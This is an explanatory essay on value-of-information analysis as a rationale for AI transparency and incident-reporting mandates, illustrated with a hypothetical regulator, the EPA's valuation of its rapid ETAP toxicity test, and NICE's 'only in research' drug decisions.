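# Value of information as a justification for transparency and reporting mandates on AI developers

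## How information gets its value from decisions

Transparency and reporting mandates on AI developers are laws that require the companies behind the most capable AI models to tell others what they know, or could find out, about the risks of those models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have such laws, which together impose three kinds of duty. A disclosure duty requires a developer to set out its safety practices. An incident-reporting duty requires it to notify an authority when something goes wrong. Under California's SB 53, developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and under the EU's AI Act, they report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office. An evaluation duty requires a developer to run structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including tests for dangerous abilities. None of these duties by itself stops a developer from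 training or releasing a model.

Supporters of transparency and reporting mandates on AI developers can justify them in two ways. First, legislators and officials will decide in the coming years whether AI needs stronger or weaker rules, and they will decide better if they know more. Second, a mandate can have a direct effect, which means it reduces risk without any later government decision. A firm that must publish its safety practices may take more care over them, even if no official ever reads what it publishes.

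An older American law works both through the information it produces and through a direct effect on behavior. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement on the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, but leaves the choice to the agency. Masinter (2020) explains in *The National Environmental Policy Act and the Value of Information* that the analysis might turn up a cheaper or less damaging alternative, or show that the project is a bad idea, and the agency can then use that information to change course. But agencies also add mitigation measures to a project partly to keep its impact below the level that requires the full statement. In 2013 the Department of Energy contracted four full statements at an average of $2.9 million, and eight of the shorter preliminary assessments at an average of $301,000. When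 an agency adds mitigation to avoid the cost of a full statement, the environment benefits from a direct effect of the law, since the agency acted to avoid producing the information.

(Masinter mentions one more benefit, that open procedures promote democratic norms whatever the agency decides. Some people will value that a good deal. It neither improves a decision nor lowers a risk, so it sits outside both justifications.)

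The distinction affects how to write a law. If a reporting duty is meant to provide information, a confidential report to one official with power to act may be enough, and the duty loses its purpose once nobody has a decision left to make. The evidence that it works is a change in government decisions. When the duty is meant to affect firms directly, publicity or penalties may matter more than what the reports contain. Such a duty can remain useful indefinitely, and the evidence to look for is a change in how firms behave.

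### Pricing information before it arrives

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from learning something before deciding. The standard treatment goes back to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published in 1961. They had separately come to think that the usual material on statistical inference was largely irrelevant to people with choices to make. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* treated information as something with a price that one can calculate in advance.

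*Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002) lays out the decision-maker's problem as a tree with four moves. First, the decision-maker chooses an experiment or chooses to run none. Second, chance determines the result. Third, the decision-maker picks an act. Fourth, the true state of the world is revealed, and every path through the tree ends in a known payoff. The best first move is found by working backward from the ends of the branches, which requires probabilities for both the experiment's result and the true state.

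This is where the prior comes in. A prior probability is the one a person holds before seeing the new evidence, and a posterior probability is the one they should hold afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a warning about some danger it runs:

P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) / P(warning)

For most interesting decisions, the prior has to come from somebody's judgment, which many statisticians of the 1950s considered disreputable. Raiffa and Schlaifer collected such judgments anyway, many from design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts were overconfident. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value half the time but did so only about a third of the time, which is a reason for caution about precise probabilities of disaster from AI. Raiffa still thought it better to base decisions on unreliable judgments than on none,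 an argument he borrowed from the statistician Jimmy Savage.

A decision-maker who has a prior can calculate what a perfect forecast would be worth. In Masinter's example, a project costs $100 and has an 80% chance of being extremely valuable and a 20% chance of being worthless. On those odds, the decision-maker should go ahead. A perfect forecast would have a 20% chance of revealing that the project will fail, which would save the $100, so the forecast's expected value is $20. That is the most anyone should pay for any study of whether the project will work.

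The general formulas appear in a tutorial for public health modellers by Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health*. Write a for an action, θ for the unknown truth, and NB(a, θ) for the net benefit of taking that action when that is the truth. E means the average over everything still uncertain. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is then

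EVPI = E[ max over a of NB(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ NB(a, θ) ]

The two terms differ only in the order of "max" and "E". In the left-hand term, the decision-maker learns the truth and picks the best action for it, and we then average over the possible truths. In the right-hand term, the decision-maker has to pick one action for all of them.

Real sources are imperfect. Call the data from some particular source Z: a toxicity test, say, or a year of incident reports. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

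EVSI = E over Z of [ max over a of E( NB(a, θ) | Z ) ] − max over a of E[ NB(a, θ) ]

Here the decision-maker sees Z, moves from prior to posterior, and picks the action that looks best on the posterior. One has to calculate this before Z exists, which means having some model of the source: how often it would raise an alarm if the danger were real, and how often if it were not. Subtract what the source costs and the remainder is the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS):

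ENBS = EVSI − cost of obtaining Z

Jackson and colleagues stress that information has value only if it changes the decision. In their example, a model estimates how many strokes a city-sized population would avoid each year if transport emitted half as much fine-particle pollution. The central estimate is 375, with a 95% range from about 120 to 800. Suppose an authority will adopt a policy only if it averts more than 500 strokes. On current evidence, it would not adopt the policy. Learning that the true number is 200 would be worth nothing, because the decision would stay the same. Learning that it is 600 would be worth 100 averted strokes, the excess over the threshold. All the value of further research on the question therefore comes from the possibility that the true number is above 500.

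### An illustrative regulator

The same arithmetic works for a government that is unsure about a new technology. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous and there is no rule, the harm is 100. A rule would prevent the harm completely, but it costs 15 whether or not the technology is dangerous. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100), while the rule has a certain loss of 15. So the regulator rightly does nothing, even though this leaves a 10% chance of losing 100.

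With perfect information, the regulator would impose the rule only in the dangerous tenth of cases. The expected loss would fall to 10% of 15, or 1.5, so perfect information is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5.

Now suppose the regulator can have a report that flags 70% of dangerous technologies and 10% of safe ones. It flags 16% of all technologies, made up of 7% that are dangerous (70% of 10%) and 9% that are safe (10% of 90%). More than half of all flags are therefore false. Even so, the posterior probability of danger after a flag is 7/16, or about 44%, and doing nothing would now mean an expected loss of about 44, so the regulator imposes the rule. After a clean report, the probability of danger drops to under 4%, and the regulator does not impose the rule. Its total expected loss is 5.4, which is the cost of the rule in the 16% of cases with a flag (2.4) plus the harm in the 3% of cases where the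 report misses a real danger (3.0). The report is therefore worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6. If it costs 1 to produce, the expected net benefit of sampling is 3.6.

Then change one number. Let the prior be 1% instead of 10% and keep the report exactly as it was.

| | 10% prior | 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag | 16% | 10.6% |
| Probability of danger after a flag | 44% | 6.6% |
| Probability of danger after a clean report | 3.6% | 0.3% |
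| Expected loss with no information | 10 | 1 |
| Expected loss with the report | 5.4 | 1 |
| Expected loss with perfect information | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Value of the report | 4.6 | 0 |
| Value of perfect information | 8.5 | 0.85 |

A flag raises the probability of danger more than sixfold, to 6.6%. But 6.6% of 100 is 6.6, well below the 15 that the rule costs, so the regulator does nothing whatever the report contains. The report is therefore worth zero, although resolving the uncertainty completely would still be worth 0.85. A report of this quality can change the choice only if the prior lies between roughly 2.5% and 35%. Below that range the regulator would not impose the rule even after a flag, and above it the regulator would impose the rule even after a clean report.

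The more remote a risk looks, the stronger the evidence has to be before anyone would act on it, and noisy incident reports may never be strong enough. This complicates the common argument that reporting duties make most sense when a risk looks remote and nobody wants to regulate yet, though that argument may still be right.

### What has to be true before a report is worth anything

The example quietly assumes several things that a real reporting law may lack.

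If information gets its value from decisions, it has none once the last decision has been made. The US Supreme Court came close to making this a legal rule in a 1989 case about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). As Masinter recounts, the Court held that an agency's duty to supplement its environmental statement depends on "the value of the new information to the still pending decisionmaking process".

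A report has value only if at least one possible result could change the decision it informs. The report in the 1% case fails this test, and a report with a higher prior can also fail it if the decision-makers weigh the costs differently. In the 10% case, if an official thinks the rule would cost 50 rather than 15, the report is worthless to that official, because even after a flag the expected loss from doing nothing is 44, which is still less than 50. A colleague who puts the cost at 15 values the same report at 4.6. Masinter notes this difficulty for NEPA, where several agencies may share a decision and want different things from it, but then assumes a single decision-maker. That assumption is much harder to justify in AI policy, which involves legislatures, agencies and courts.

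For information to have value, somebody also has to be able to act on it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows this with a small model. Everyone in a community owns the same amount of corn now and will own more or less of it later, depending on which of two states of the world comes about. They can trade claims to corn, but nobody can plant it or store it. If an outsider offered to tell the whole community which state is coming, the community should pay nothing, because the news would only move prices and everybody would end up with the corn they would have had anyway. Expected utility is 9.537 with or without the news. For one person who gets the news privately, it rises to 10.21, because that person can trade at the old prices. Strong private demand for information therefore doesn't prove that the public gains from it. Hirshleifer then lets people invest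 a little corn in a harvest that yields a return in only one of the states. The same public news now has social value because people can use it to decide whether to invest.

A regulator with no legal power over AI models cannot use reports about them to make better regulatory decisions. The reports can still have value if they reach a legislature that might grant the regulator that power, but then the analysis should focus on the legislature's decision.

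Finally, the information has to arrive in time. In *Background on Value of Information Analyses and Overview of Published Framework*, a set of slides on toxicity testing, Greg Paoli subtracts both the cost of delay and the price of a test from the test's value, so a slow enough test can be worse than no test. Delay is also a common complaint about NEPA. One government study that Masinter cites found that a full statement takes 4.6 years on average, though Masinter adds that it is hard to know how much of the delay NEPA causes, because projects of that size have many other reasons to run late.

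### When knowing more can hurt

For a single rational decision-maker, the value of a report before subtracting its cost can't be negative, because the regulator can always do what it would have done without the report. So for each possible result, the best action given that result is at least as good as the action the regulator would otherwise have taken. This remains true on average over all the results, so EVSI is never below zero. It is above zero as soon as there is some chance of a result that makes a different action strictly better.

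Philosophers usually credit the argument to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967 for decision-makers who follow Savage's theory of rational choice, but it is older. Specialists already knew about an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

However, this result depends on the regulator acting rationally. Suppose that in the 1% case the regulator imposes the rule after every flag, perhaps because ignoring one would bring bad press. About 93% of those flags are false alarms, so the expected loss rises from 1 to nearly 1.9, and the regulator would have been better off without the report. The proof also requires precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least under the plausible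 existing theories of how such people should choose. An official who will say only that the danger is "somewhere between 1% and 10%" is one of those people.

The larger exception concerns other people. Good's decision-maker plays against nature, which, unlike a company, does not change its behaviour because someone is watching. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that when one player's information changes, all of the players may adjust, and as a result a player can prefer to know less. That can happen even when the game has a single equilibrium both before and after the change, so it does not come from comparing the wrong pair of outcomes. In a zero-sum game, where one side gains whatever the other loses, more information cannot hurt the player who gets it, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) confirms. That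 guarantee does not extend to a regulator and an AI developer, whose game is not zero-sum because both would lose from a catastrophe and both can gain from a useful product.

A reporting duty could leave the regulator worse off. Suppose some developers test less because they learn that they will have to report whatever they find and that reports bring rules. In the 10% example, let the share of dangers that get flagged fall from 70% to 20%, and let the probability of danger rise from 10% to 12% because developers now miss problems they would have found and fixed. Even if the regulator makes the best possible use of these poorer reports, its expected loss is 11.3, compared with 10 under no reporting duty.

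Developers may equally react in the other direction, which is the direct effect again. If having to report makes them careful enough to lower the probability of danger from 10% to 2%, the expected loss falls from 10 to 2 before any official reads a report. At 2%, though, the report can no longer change the regulator's choice, so its value as information drops from 4.6 to zero. The benefits behind the two justifications for a reporting duty therefore can't simply be added together, because a large benefit of one kind may leave little of the other.

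## The US Environmental Protection Agency's valuation of a faster toxicity test

Regulators have known about value-of-information analysis for decades but have seldom used it to make decisions. Yokota and Thompson (2004), in *Value of Information Analysis in Environmental Health Risk Management Decisions*, reviewed the published applications and found that those in environmental health were still "largely demonstrative". They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of the mathematics. A chemical's potency can fall anywhere on a continuous range, so an analyst has to find the best action for every result a study might produce, then average over all those results and the whole range of potencies. Analysts also had trouble describing the decision, putting a value on health outcomes, and handling inputs that were uncertain or differed from person to person.

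Early analysts often avoided this problem by using very simple models. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes one that classed each chemical as a carcinogen or non-carcinogen and each lifetime rodent test result as positive or negative. Under that model, the test was not worth its cost for most chemicals.

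Computer simulation can now handle continuous ranges, but other obstacles remain. According to slides by the consulting firm IEc, scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency judged at a 2010 workshop that value-of-information analysis can be useful but needs extensive data, including data on how each new finding would change the probabilities behind a decision. In medicine, too, researchers have rarely used the method to set priorities or design studies, according to a notice for a June 2026 session at the Society for Medical Decision Making.

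An early analysis, *Tiered Chemical Testing* (Yokota, Gray and colleagues, 2004), concerned a real program. In December 2000, EPA asked manufacturers to voluntarily sponsor toxicity tests for 23 chemicals to assess the risks to children. The tests came in tiers, and after each tier someone had to decide whether the information was good enough to stop. The analysis examined how further test results would affect a regulator's decision about a chemical. It included the cost of delaying controls during testing, and it assumed that, without human data, a regulator could not act on a chemical until it had been studied in animals.

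They then found the best testing strategy for each of three possible aims. The regulator might maximize net benefits to society, control exposure as tightly as possible while benefits still exceeded costs, or control it as far as technology allowed whenever the lifetime cancer risk passed a set level. Where the three aims called for different actions, the net benefits differed greatly. The value of more toxicity testing also depended on how much of the chemical reached people and on what controls would cost, neither of which a toxicity test measures.

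### A five-day study and a two-year study

Two decades later, EPA applied the same ideas to its own decision about whether to use a quick new toxicity test. About 42,000 chemicals are in active commercial use in the United States. According to the draft report, *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), only 15% of them have a repeated-dose animal study, and under 2% have a published health assessment from EPA or the federal registry of toxic substances.

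The traditional way to fill the gap is to dose rodents for two years and examine them for disease. EPA assumed that such a study takes four years in total and costs $4 million, and that turning it into an official safe daily dose takes another four years. The faster alternative, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP), takes around six months and costs about $200,000. Laboratory staff dose rats for five days, measure gene activity in at least 12 tissues, and look for the dose below which groups of related genes show no coordinated change. EPA converts that dose to a human equivalent and divides it by a safety margin. For a fluorinated chemical called MOPA, the most sensitive tissue was the uterus, and the human equivalent was 0.0279 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by a safety margin of 300 gave a safe dose of about 0.00009 milligrams per kilogram per day.

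ETAP is less precise than the traditional study and doesn't identify the disease that a chemical causes, but its results seem fairly close to EPA's existing values. *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, 2024) compared safe doses derived from gene activity with those values for 20 chemicals, and the two typically differed by a factor of 2.3. One of the larger differences was for dichloroacetic acid, whose gene-activity dose was almost nine times higher than EPA's existing value, and so less protective.

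### Building the model

EPA set its prior for the toxicity of an untested chemical by treating the chemical as a random draw from 608 chemicals that agencies had already assessed. Their potencies span about a millionfold range, which EPA converted into a standard deviation of 0.912 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Under this prior, about one untested chemical in seven is at least ten times as potent as the median.

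For exposure, EPA used modelled estimates for 1,578 chemicals. It split them into three groups by typical exposure (low, medium and high), and split each of those into three by how much exposure varies from person to person. This gave nine baseline scenarios. The share of the population that a chemical harms, R, is then the share of people whose exposure exceeds the dose they can tolerate:

R = Φ( (μ_exp − μ_tox) / √(σ_exp² + σ_tox²) )

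Here μ_exp is the typical exposure and μ_tox the typical harmful dose, both as logarithms. The two σ terms measure how much exposure and tolerance vary between people, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose typical exposure is one hundredth of the typical harmful dose, and the denominator is 0.8. The chemical then harms 0.6% of people. If it is ten times more potent, it harms nearly 11%.

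A test narrows the uncertainty about μ_tox. If u₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the error of the test, the standard deviation afterwards, u, follows from

u² = s²u₀² / (s² + u₀²)

Under this formula, when the prior is wide, a rough test provides most of the improvement that a much better test would. Starting from 0.912, a test with an error of 0.5 would reduce the uncertainty to 0.44, and one with an error of 0.3 would reduce it to 0.28. These two errors are illustrative, not EPA's.

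EPA modelled two kinds of regulator making the decision. The benefit-weighing regulator chooses the cut in exposure that minimises the expected total of health and control costs, so it can always decide, however poor the evidence. The target-risk regulator ignores control costs. It acts only when there is a 95% probability that the risk exceeds a fixed target, and EPA assumed that it then cuts exposure by 90%. If there is a 95% probability that the risk is below the target, it leaves the chemical alone. Otherwise, it cannot decide and does nothing until more evidence arrives.

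In the baseline, EPA assumed that the whole US population of 330 million was exposed and that each case of illness cost $10,000 a year, and it counted costs over 20 years at a 5% discount rate. It based the cost of control on the cost of reducing common air pollutants, with a maximum of $23.1 billion a year.

The new element was time. The usual expected value of sample information treats a result as if it arrived the moment somebody asked for it. Hagiwara and colleagues introduced the expected value of *delayed* sample information, in which no control begins until the test and the assessment are finished and health costs keep accruing in the meantime. The difference between the two values is the cost of delay. The expected net benefit of sampling therefore becomes

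net benefit = value of an immediate result − cost of delay − cost of the test

### The results

In *Case Study Results*, Hagiwara uses the draft figures to calculate values for the benefit-weighing regulator in the middle scenario. Removing all uncertainty about toxicity would be worth $154 billion. If results arrived instantly, ETAP would be worth $133 billion and the traditional study $143 billion, so the rougher test captures most of the possible gain. But waiting six months for ETAP costs $12 billion, and waiting eight years for the traditional assessment costs $169 billion. This leaves ETAP with a net value of $121 billion and the traditional assessment with a net value of minus $26 billion. The price of the tests themselves is too small to change these rounded figures.

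The traditional assessment is worse than no test because, without a test, the benefit-weighing regulator would act on the prior alone and cut exposure by 78% in the middle scenario. Testing delays that cut by eight years, and the harm from uncontrolled exposure during the delay exceeds the added benefit of a better-judged cut later.

*Value of Information Case Study* (Paoli, October 2023) reports that, for the benefit-weighing regulator, ETAP was better than the traditional assessment in all 153 scenarios. ETAP's net benefit was nevertheless negative in 29 scenarios, compared with 73 for the traditional assessment. In those 29 scenarios, the regulator would have done best to decide at once without ordering either test.

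*EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), the final report, was released in June and showed the same pattern. Harrill's summary of the final results covers 180 scenarios for each regulator. For the benefit-weighing regulator, ETAP was the best choice in 82% of them and no testing was best in the other 18%, or about 32 scenarios, so the traditional assessment was best in none. The table gives the final net benefits, in billions of dollars, for the three baseline scenarios in which exposure varies moderately between people.

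| Typical exposure | Benefit-weighing regulator, ETAP | Benefit-weighing regulator, traditional | Target-risk regulator, ETAP | Target-risk regulator, traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 100.9 | −25.9 | 217 | 135 |
| High | −9.8 | −849 | 1,403 | 669 |

ETAP does somewhat worse in the final version than in the draft. Its net benefit in the middle scenario fell from $121 billion to $101 billion, probably because EPA added uncertainty to its results. The net benefit was negative in all three high-exposure scenarios, whereas in the draft it was negative in only one of the nine baseline scenarios, the one where exposure was highest and most variable.

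Testing is worth less to the benefit-weighing regulator when exposure is high or the illness is more serious, because the case for immediate control is already strong. When Hagiwara raised the annual cost of a case from $10,000 to $110,000, a figure meant to represent deaths, even ETAP's net benefit turned negative in the middle scenario. Cheaper controls also reduced the value of testing. Past a certain point, higher stakes make information less valuable because the regulator should act without waiting for it.

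The target-risk regulator gets the opposite answer for the same chemicals. In the high-exposure row, ETAP is worth $1.4 trillion to this regulator and minus $10 billion to the other. The target-risk regulator won't act without strong evidence, so waiting for a test doesn't delay action, and any result that permits action looks enormously valuable. This regulator also ignores control costs. Much of the $1.4 trillion therefore measures the harm done by a rule that forbids acting on the prior.

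The dollar figures deserve little trust, because a trillion dollars is a very high value for one chemical and depends on every American being exposed to it. The ranking of the tests is more reliable. ETAP usually stayed ahead when EPA varied the population, the time horizon, the price of the tests and the discount rate.

### When a rough answer is worth more

A rough result can be worth more than a precise one if it comes soon enough. In the final figures for the middle scenario, the traditional assessment's extra precision is worth about $31 billion to the benefit-weighing regulator, and each year of waiting costs a little over $20 billion. By this estimate, the traditional assessment would have to take less than two years in total to be worth more than ETAP, but dosing the animals alone takes two years. To be worth more than no test, it would have to finish within six to seven years.

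In the low-exposure row, however, the target-risk regulator does better with the slow study, because little harm accrues during the wait and a less precise result often doesn't give this regulator the high confidence it needs to act.

EPA's model also assumes that a regulator chooses only one of the two tests and leaves exposure uncontrolled until the result comes in. But a regulator could impose a provisional control and revise it later, which would remove much of the harm from delay. A regulator could also use the quick test first and get a better result later. EPA says it may retire an ETAP value once somebody publishes traditional studies and an assessment based on them.

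A duty to report AI incidents involves a similar choice between a brief notice within days and a full investigation months later. EPA's figures support the early notice if harm is accumulating in the meantime and some official would act on an incomplete account. An authority that insists on near-certainty before it acts would benefit much less from early notices.

### The reviewers' objections

EPA asked its Board of Scientific Counselors, outside experts who advise its research office, to review the draft. In its *Responses to Charge Questions*, the board called the analysis "ambitious and appropriate" and accepted its main result, that society should prefer a quick, cheap test to a slow one if both give about the same safe dose. The reviewers thought this was close to obvious, but they warned against using it to abolish traditional assessments elsewhere.

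Their most important objection concerned the prior. EPA had assumed that nothing was known about the chemical, which is true of few chemicals. Someone may have already measured the dose that kills half of a group of animals, or may be able to estimate toxicity from the chemical's structure. Such evidence would narrow the prior and could change which test is best. Another problem is that EPA drew the prior from the 608 chemicals that agencies had already assessed. Agencies presumably start with the chemicals that worry them, so these may be more toxic than the thousands that remain untested.

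The reviewers also questioned the eight-year estimate for a traditional assessment, since the whole comparison depends on time, and asked EPA to try six. Harrill's list of inputs for the final version has traditional assessments lasting 6, 8 and 14 years, and ETAPs lasting up to two.

According to EPA's *Board of Scientific Counselors Executive Committee Virtual Meeting Summary* (2024), a panel member asked at the October 2023 meeting whether the analysts had tried discount rates of 3% and 7% as well as 5%. Paoli answered that the conclusions did not depend on the choice of rate.

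EPA made smaller changes to its estimates of the cost of control. The reviewers pointed out that the cost of cleaning the air is a poor guide to the cost of controlling chemicals that people swallow, and suggested using EPA's own analysis of limits on fluorinated chemicals in drinking water. Rusty Thomas, who directed the EPA center behind ETAP, promised improvements but said that the recommendations needed more thought. The final inputs still include the $23.1 billion figure, along with a far lower one based on European chemical restrictions.

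The price of the tests has little effect on the results, although the reviewers thought it was one of the main influences. In the middle scenario, the traditional study costs $4 million and the delay costs $169 billion, about 40,000 times as much. The price matters only if EPA has a fixed budget for testing, in which case it can run 20 ETAPs for the price of one traditional study.

They also noted that ETAP gives a safe dose without showing which organ a chemical damages or how, that EPA had put no value on that missing knowledge, and that EPA had compared only two methods when others exist. Simon, Ryman and Becker (2024), in *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold*, took up the last point by applying EPA's framework to a method that requires no new test and assigns the chemical a conservative safe dose based on what is known about similar ones. It beat both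 ETAP and the traditional assessment on cost of delay and return on investment. Ryman and Becker work for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, and Becker also sat on EPA's review panel. Still, their result follows from EPA's model, which gives so much weight to speed that looking up a number will tend to beat running an experiment, provided the number is about right.

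### Use in actual decisions

EPA's adoption of ETAP in March 2024 is the closest thing to a decision that rested on this analysis. The draft and its review preceded the adoption and supported the case for it, but the final report came three months afterward. EPA's web page *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, last updated in July 2025, describes the purpose and results of the analysis but doesn't mention any regulatory decision that it determined.

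EPA also doesn't seem to use value-of-information analysis to choose which chemicals to test, where it might help most. In the process Harrill described in 2024, EPA offices, states and tribal representatives nominate chemicals and give their reasons, and EPA aims to release three to five ETAPs a year. At five a year, covering the chemicals in commerce that lack a repeated-dose study would take about 7,000 years. The board had encouraged EPA to run the analysis on individual chemicals, partly because it could show when the evidence was already good enough for a decision.

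EPA may also have become less able to act as the benefit-weighing regulator in its own model. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that in a recent final rule on air pollution, the agency estimated the costs to industry but only listed some of the health effects and put no money value on the health benefits, a sharp break with past practice. Such a regulator can still hold a chemical to a target risk. But without a value for the illness that a control would prevent, nobody can calculate a test's worth to a benefit-weighing regulator or the cost of waiting for the test.

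## British decisions to fund medicines while evidence is collected

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) repeatedly faces the kind of decision that value-of-information analysis was designed for. Its committees decide whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for a treatment. They measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health and a year in poorer health counts for less. They compare the cost per QALY with a threshold, usually £20,000 to £30,000. *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's work from 1999 to 2018, found that it relied on these tools throughout that period. The EPA's analysts had to assume a regulator, a rule for acting and a cost of illness, whereas a NICE committee starts with equivalents of all three. The computer model that the committee uses to judge a treatment can also be used to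 estimate the value of more evidence.

A committee can approve a treatment or reject it. It can also approve it with research, so that all eligible patients can have it while researchers study it, or recommend it "only in research", so that only patients who join a study can have it. About 4% of NICE's recommendations between 1999 and early 2007 were "only in research".

The health economist Karl Claxton argued in 1999 that a health service should fund whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate, and decide separately whether more research is worth funding. *The Cost Effectiveness of Ecotherapy as a Healthcare Intervention* describes this as the accepted approach in NICE's framework. But the two decisions often affect each other. Once NICE approves a drug, its manufacturer has little reason to run another trial, and doctors are unlikely to think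 it ethical to withhold the drug from half the patients in a trial. In *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) therefore treated the loss of such evidence as a drawback of approval.

### From one patient to a population

Doctors can apply the result of one trial to every later patient, so the value of the trial grows with the number of patients:

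net value of research = value of information per patient × number of future patients − cost of research

One example is enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), in which a machine squeezes the legs in time with the heartbeat to relieve chronic angina. NICE never ruled on it, but the analysis followed NICE's methods. EECP costs £4,744 per patient and adds 0.245 QALYs, or £19,391 per QALY. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the NHS could produce 0.237 QALYs by spending the same £4,744 elsewhere. The net gain is only 0.0074 QALYs per patient, worth £149.

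About 109,800 people already had the condition, and 9,500 more would develop it each year. If the NHS used EECP for ten years, the expected net gain would be 1,405 QALYs, or £28 million. Under Claxton's 1999 rule, that expected gain is enough to approve EECP.

The evidence was weak, however. A single randomized trial had followed patients for 12 months, and the analysts had to ask clinical experts how long the benefit would last. When they ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, standard care was better than EECP in 57% of the runs. EECP was still slightly better on average because its advantage in the other 43% was larger. Approving EECP would cause no loss in those 43% but sometimes a large loss in the rest. The average loss across all the runs was 9,287 QALYs, or £186 million. This is the expected value of perfect information for the whole population, equal to about £980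 for each of roughly 189,000 patients, with later patients counting for slightly less.

A trial costing £10 million would use money that could otherwise buy 500 QALYs, so research looks well worth funding. The answer can differ for a rarer condition. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* estimated the population value of perfect information about a method of repairing complex aortic aneurysms at only about £11 million. That rules out a large, long trial, though a short trial or a well-designed observational study might still be worthwhile.

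### Whether patients should wait for the result

The £186 million figure assumes that perfect information is available immediately. Claxton and colleagues also compared NICE's options when research takes three or seven years to produce results. The table shows the QALYs gained compared with rejecting EECP, before subtracting research costs.

| Decision on EECP | Research takes 3 years | Research takes 7 years |
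|---|---|---|
| Approve, with no research | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approve with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |
| Perfect information at the start | 10,692 | 10,692 |

Restricting EECP to research is better than approving it while research continues, because both options produce the same evidence but approval commits money that the NHS can't get back. Machines account for 19% of the total cost and last ten years, so if NICE reversed its approval after three years, the NHS would already have paid for the seven unused years. The cost of treating each patient also comes at the start, and the health benefits take 14 years to outweigh it. Because this kind of angina is chronic, most patients can wait for the result and have the treatment later if it works. On these figures, "only in research" remains the better choice as long as the research produces results within nine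 years.

Claxton and colleagues reached the opposite recommendation for clopidogrel, an anti-clotting drug for people with acute heart problems, and favoured approving it. The most valuable missing evidence concerned the drug's effect on deaths, which would take a randomized trial to measure, and approval would probably make that trial impossible. But patients with acute heart problems can't wait years for the results before being treated. The analysts also expected the patent to expire after seven years and the price to fall by three quarters, which would make the drug good value almost whatever the trial found. Restricting clopidogrel to research would be worthwhile only if the trial reported within three years. If the trial were certain to report but took four years, or took one year but had only a 50% chance of being completed, NICE should approve the drug immediately.

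"Only in research" resembles the staged release of an AI system, while approval with research is closer to a law that lets developers keep selling their models as long as they report on them. Approval with research is easier to defend when delay would deprive users of large benefits and the government can easily reverse its decision.

The threat of a research-only decision can also lead manufacturers to produce evidence earlier. A manufacturer facing that threat can accept limited sales, cut the price until approval becomes the better option, or run the trial before asking for approval. This makes it an information-forcing rule, one that pushes whoever is best placed to produce information to do so. Having the evidence ready at launch would have been worth £54 million to £80 million to the NHS for clopidogrel and £62 million to £134 million for EECP, depending on how long the research would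 otherwise have taken.

### The multiple sclerosis scheme

In 2002, the British government granted access to four multiple sclerosis drugs in exchange for data. That January, NICE had declined to recommend the drugs, three beta interferons and glatiramer acetate. Trials lasting two to three years had found that they reduced relapses by about 30%, but nobody knew whether they slowed disability over the long run, and whether they were worth their price depended on that. Patients, doctors and manufacturers objected, and NICE suggested that the Department of Health and the four companies find a cost-effective way to supply them.

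*The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes the deal, under which the NHS would pay for the drugs while doctors tracked their patients' disability for ten years. If the results differed from the target by more than an agreed margin, the price would change to keep the cost of a QALY at or below £36,000, a ceiling already above NICE's usual range. The Pharma Letter's *UK Department of Health's 'money back' deal for MS drugs questioned* gives the margin as 20%.

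Recruitment went well, with more than 5,000 patients joining at about 70 hospitals, but finding a comparison group was much harder. Doctors and patients would not have accepted a trial in which some people got no treatment, and the companies refused to allow randomization between their products. The analysts therefore used old records of untreated Canadians to estimate how the patients would have fared without the drugs.

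The first analysis, meant to cover two years of treatment, did not appear until 2009, seven years into the scheme. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Multiple Sclerosis drugs scheme ‘a costly failure’*, patients had done much worse than predicted. The scheme's scientific advisers thought it too early to change prices, so the NHS kept paying an estimated £50 million a year. Critics calculated that an assessment completed after two years could have saved the NHS about £250 million.

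That figure depends on the early result, which may have been wrong. The first comparison used records from Ontario that did not allow for improvement in a patient's disability, although some patients do improve. When the analysts switched to records from British Columbia, the results looked much better. After six years, the drugs were on track to meet the target, so there was no longer a case for cutting their prices. The analysts had a sound reason to switch, but they did so after a bad result, and companies with money at stake helped govern the scheme. Pickin and colleagues had warned that such conflicts of interest might be the greatest threat to finding out whether the drugs were worth their cost.

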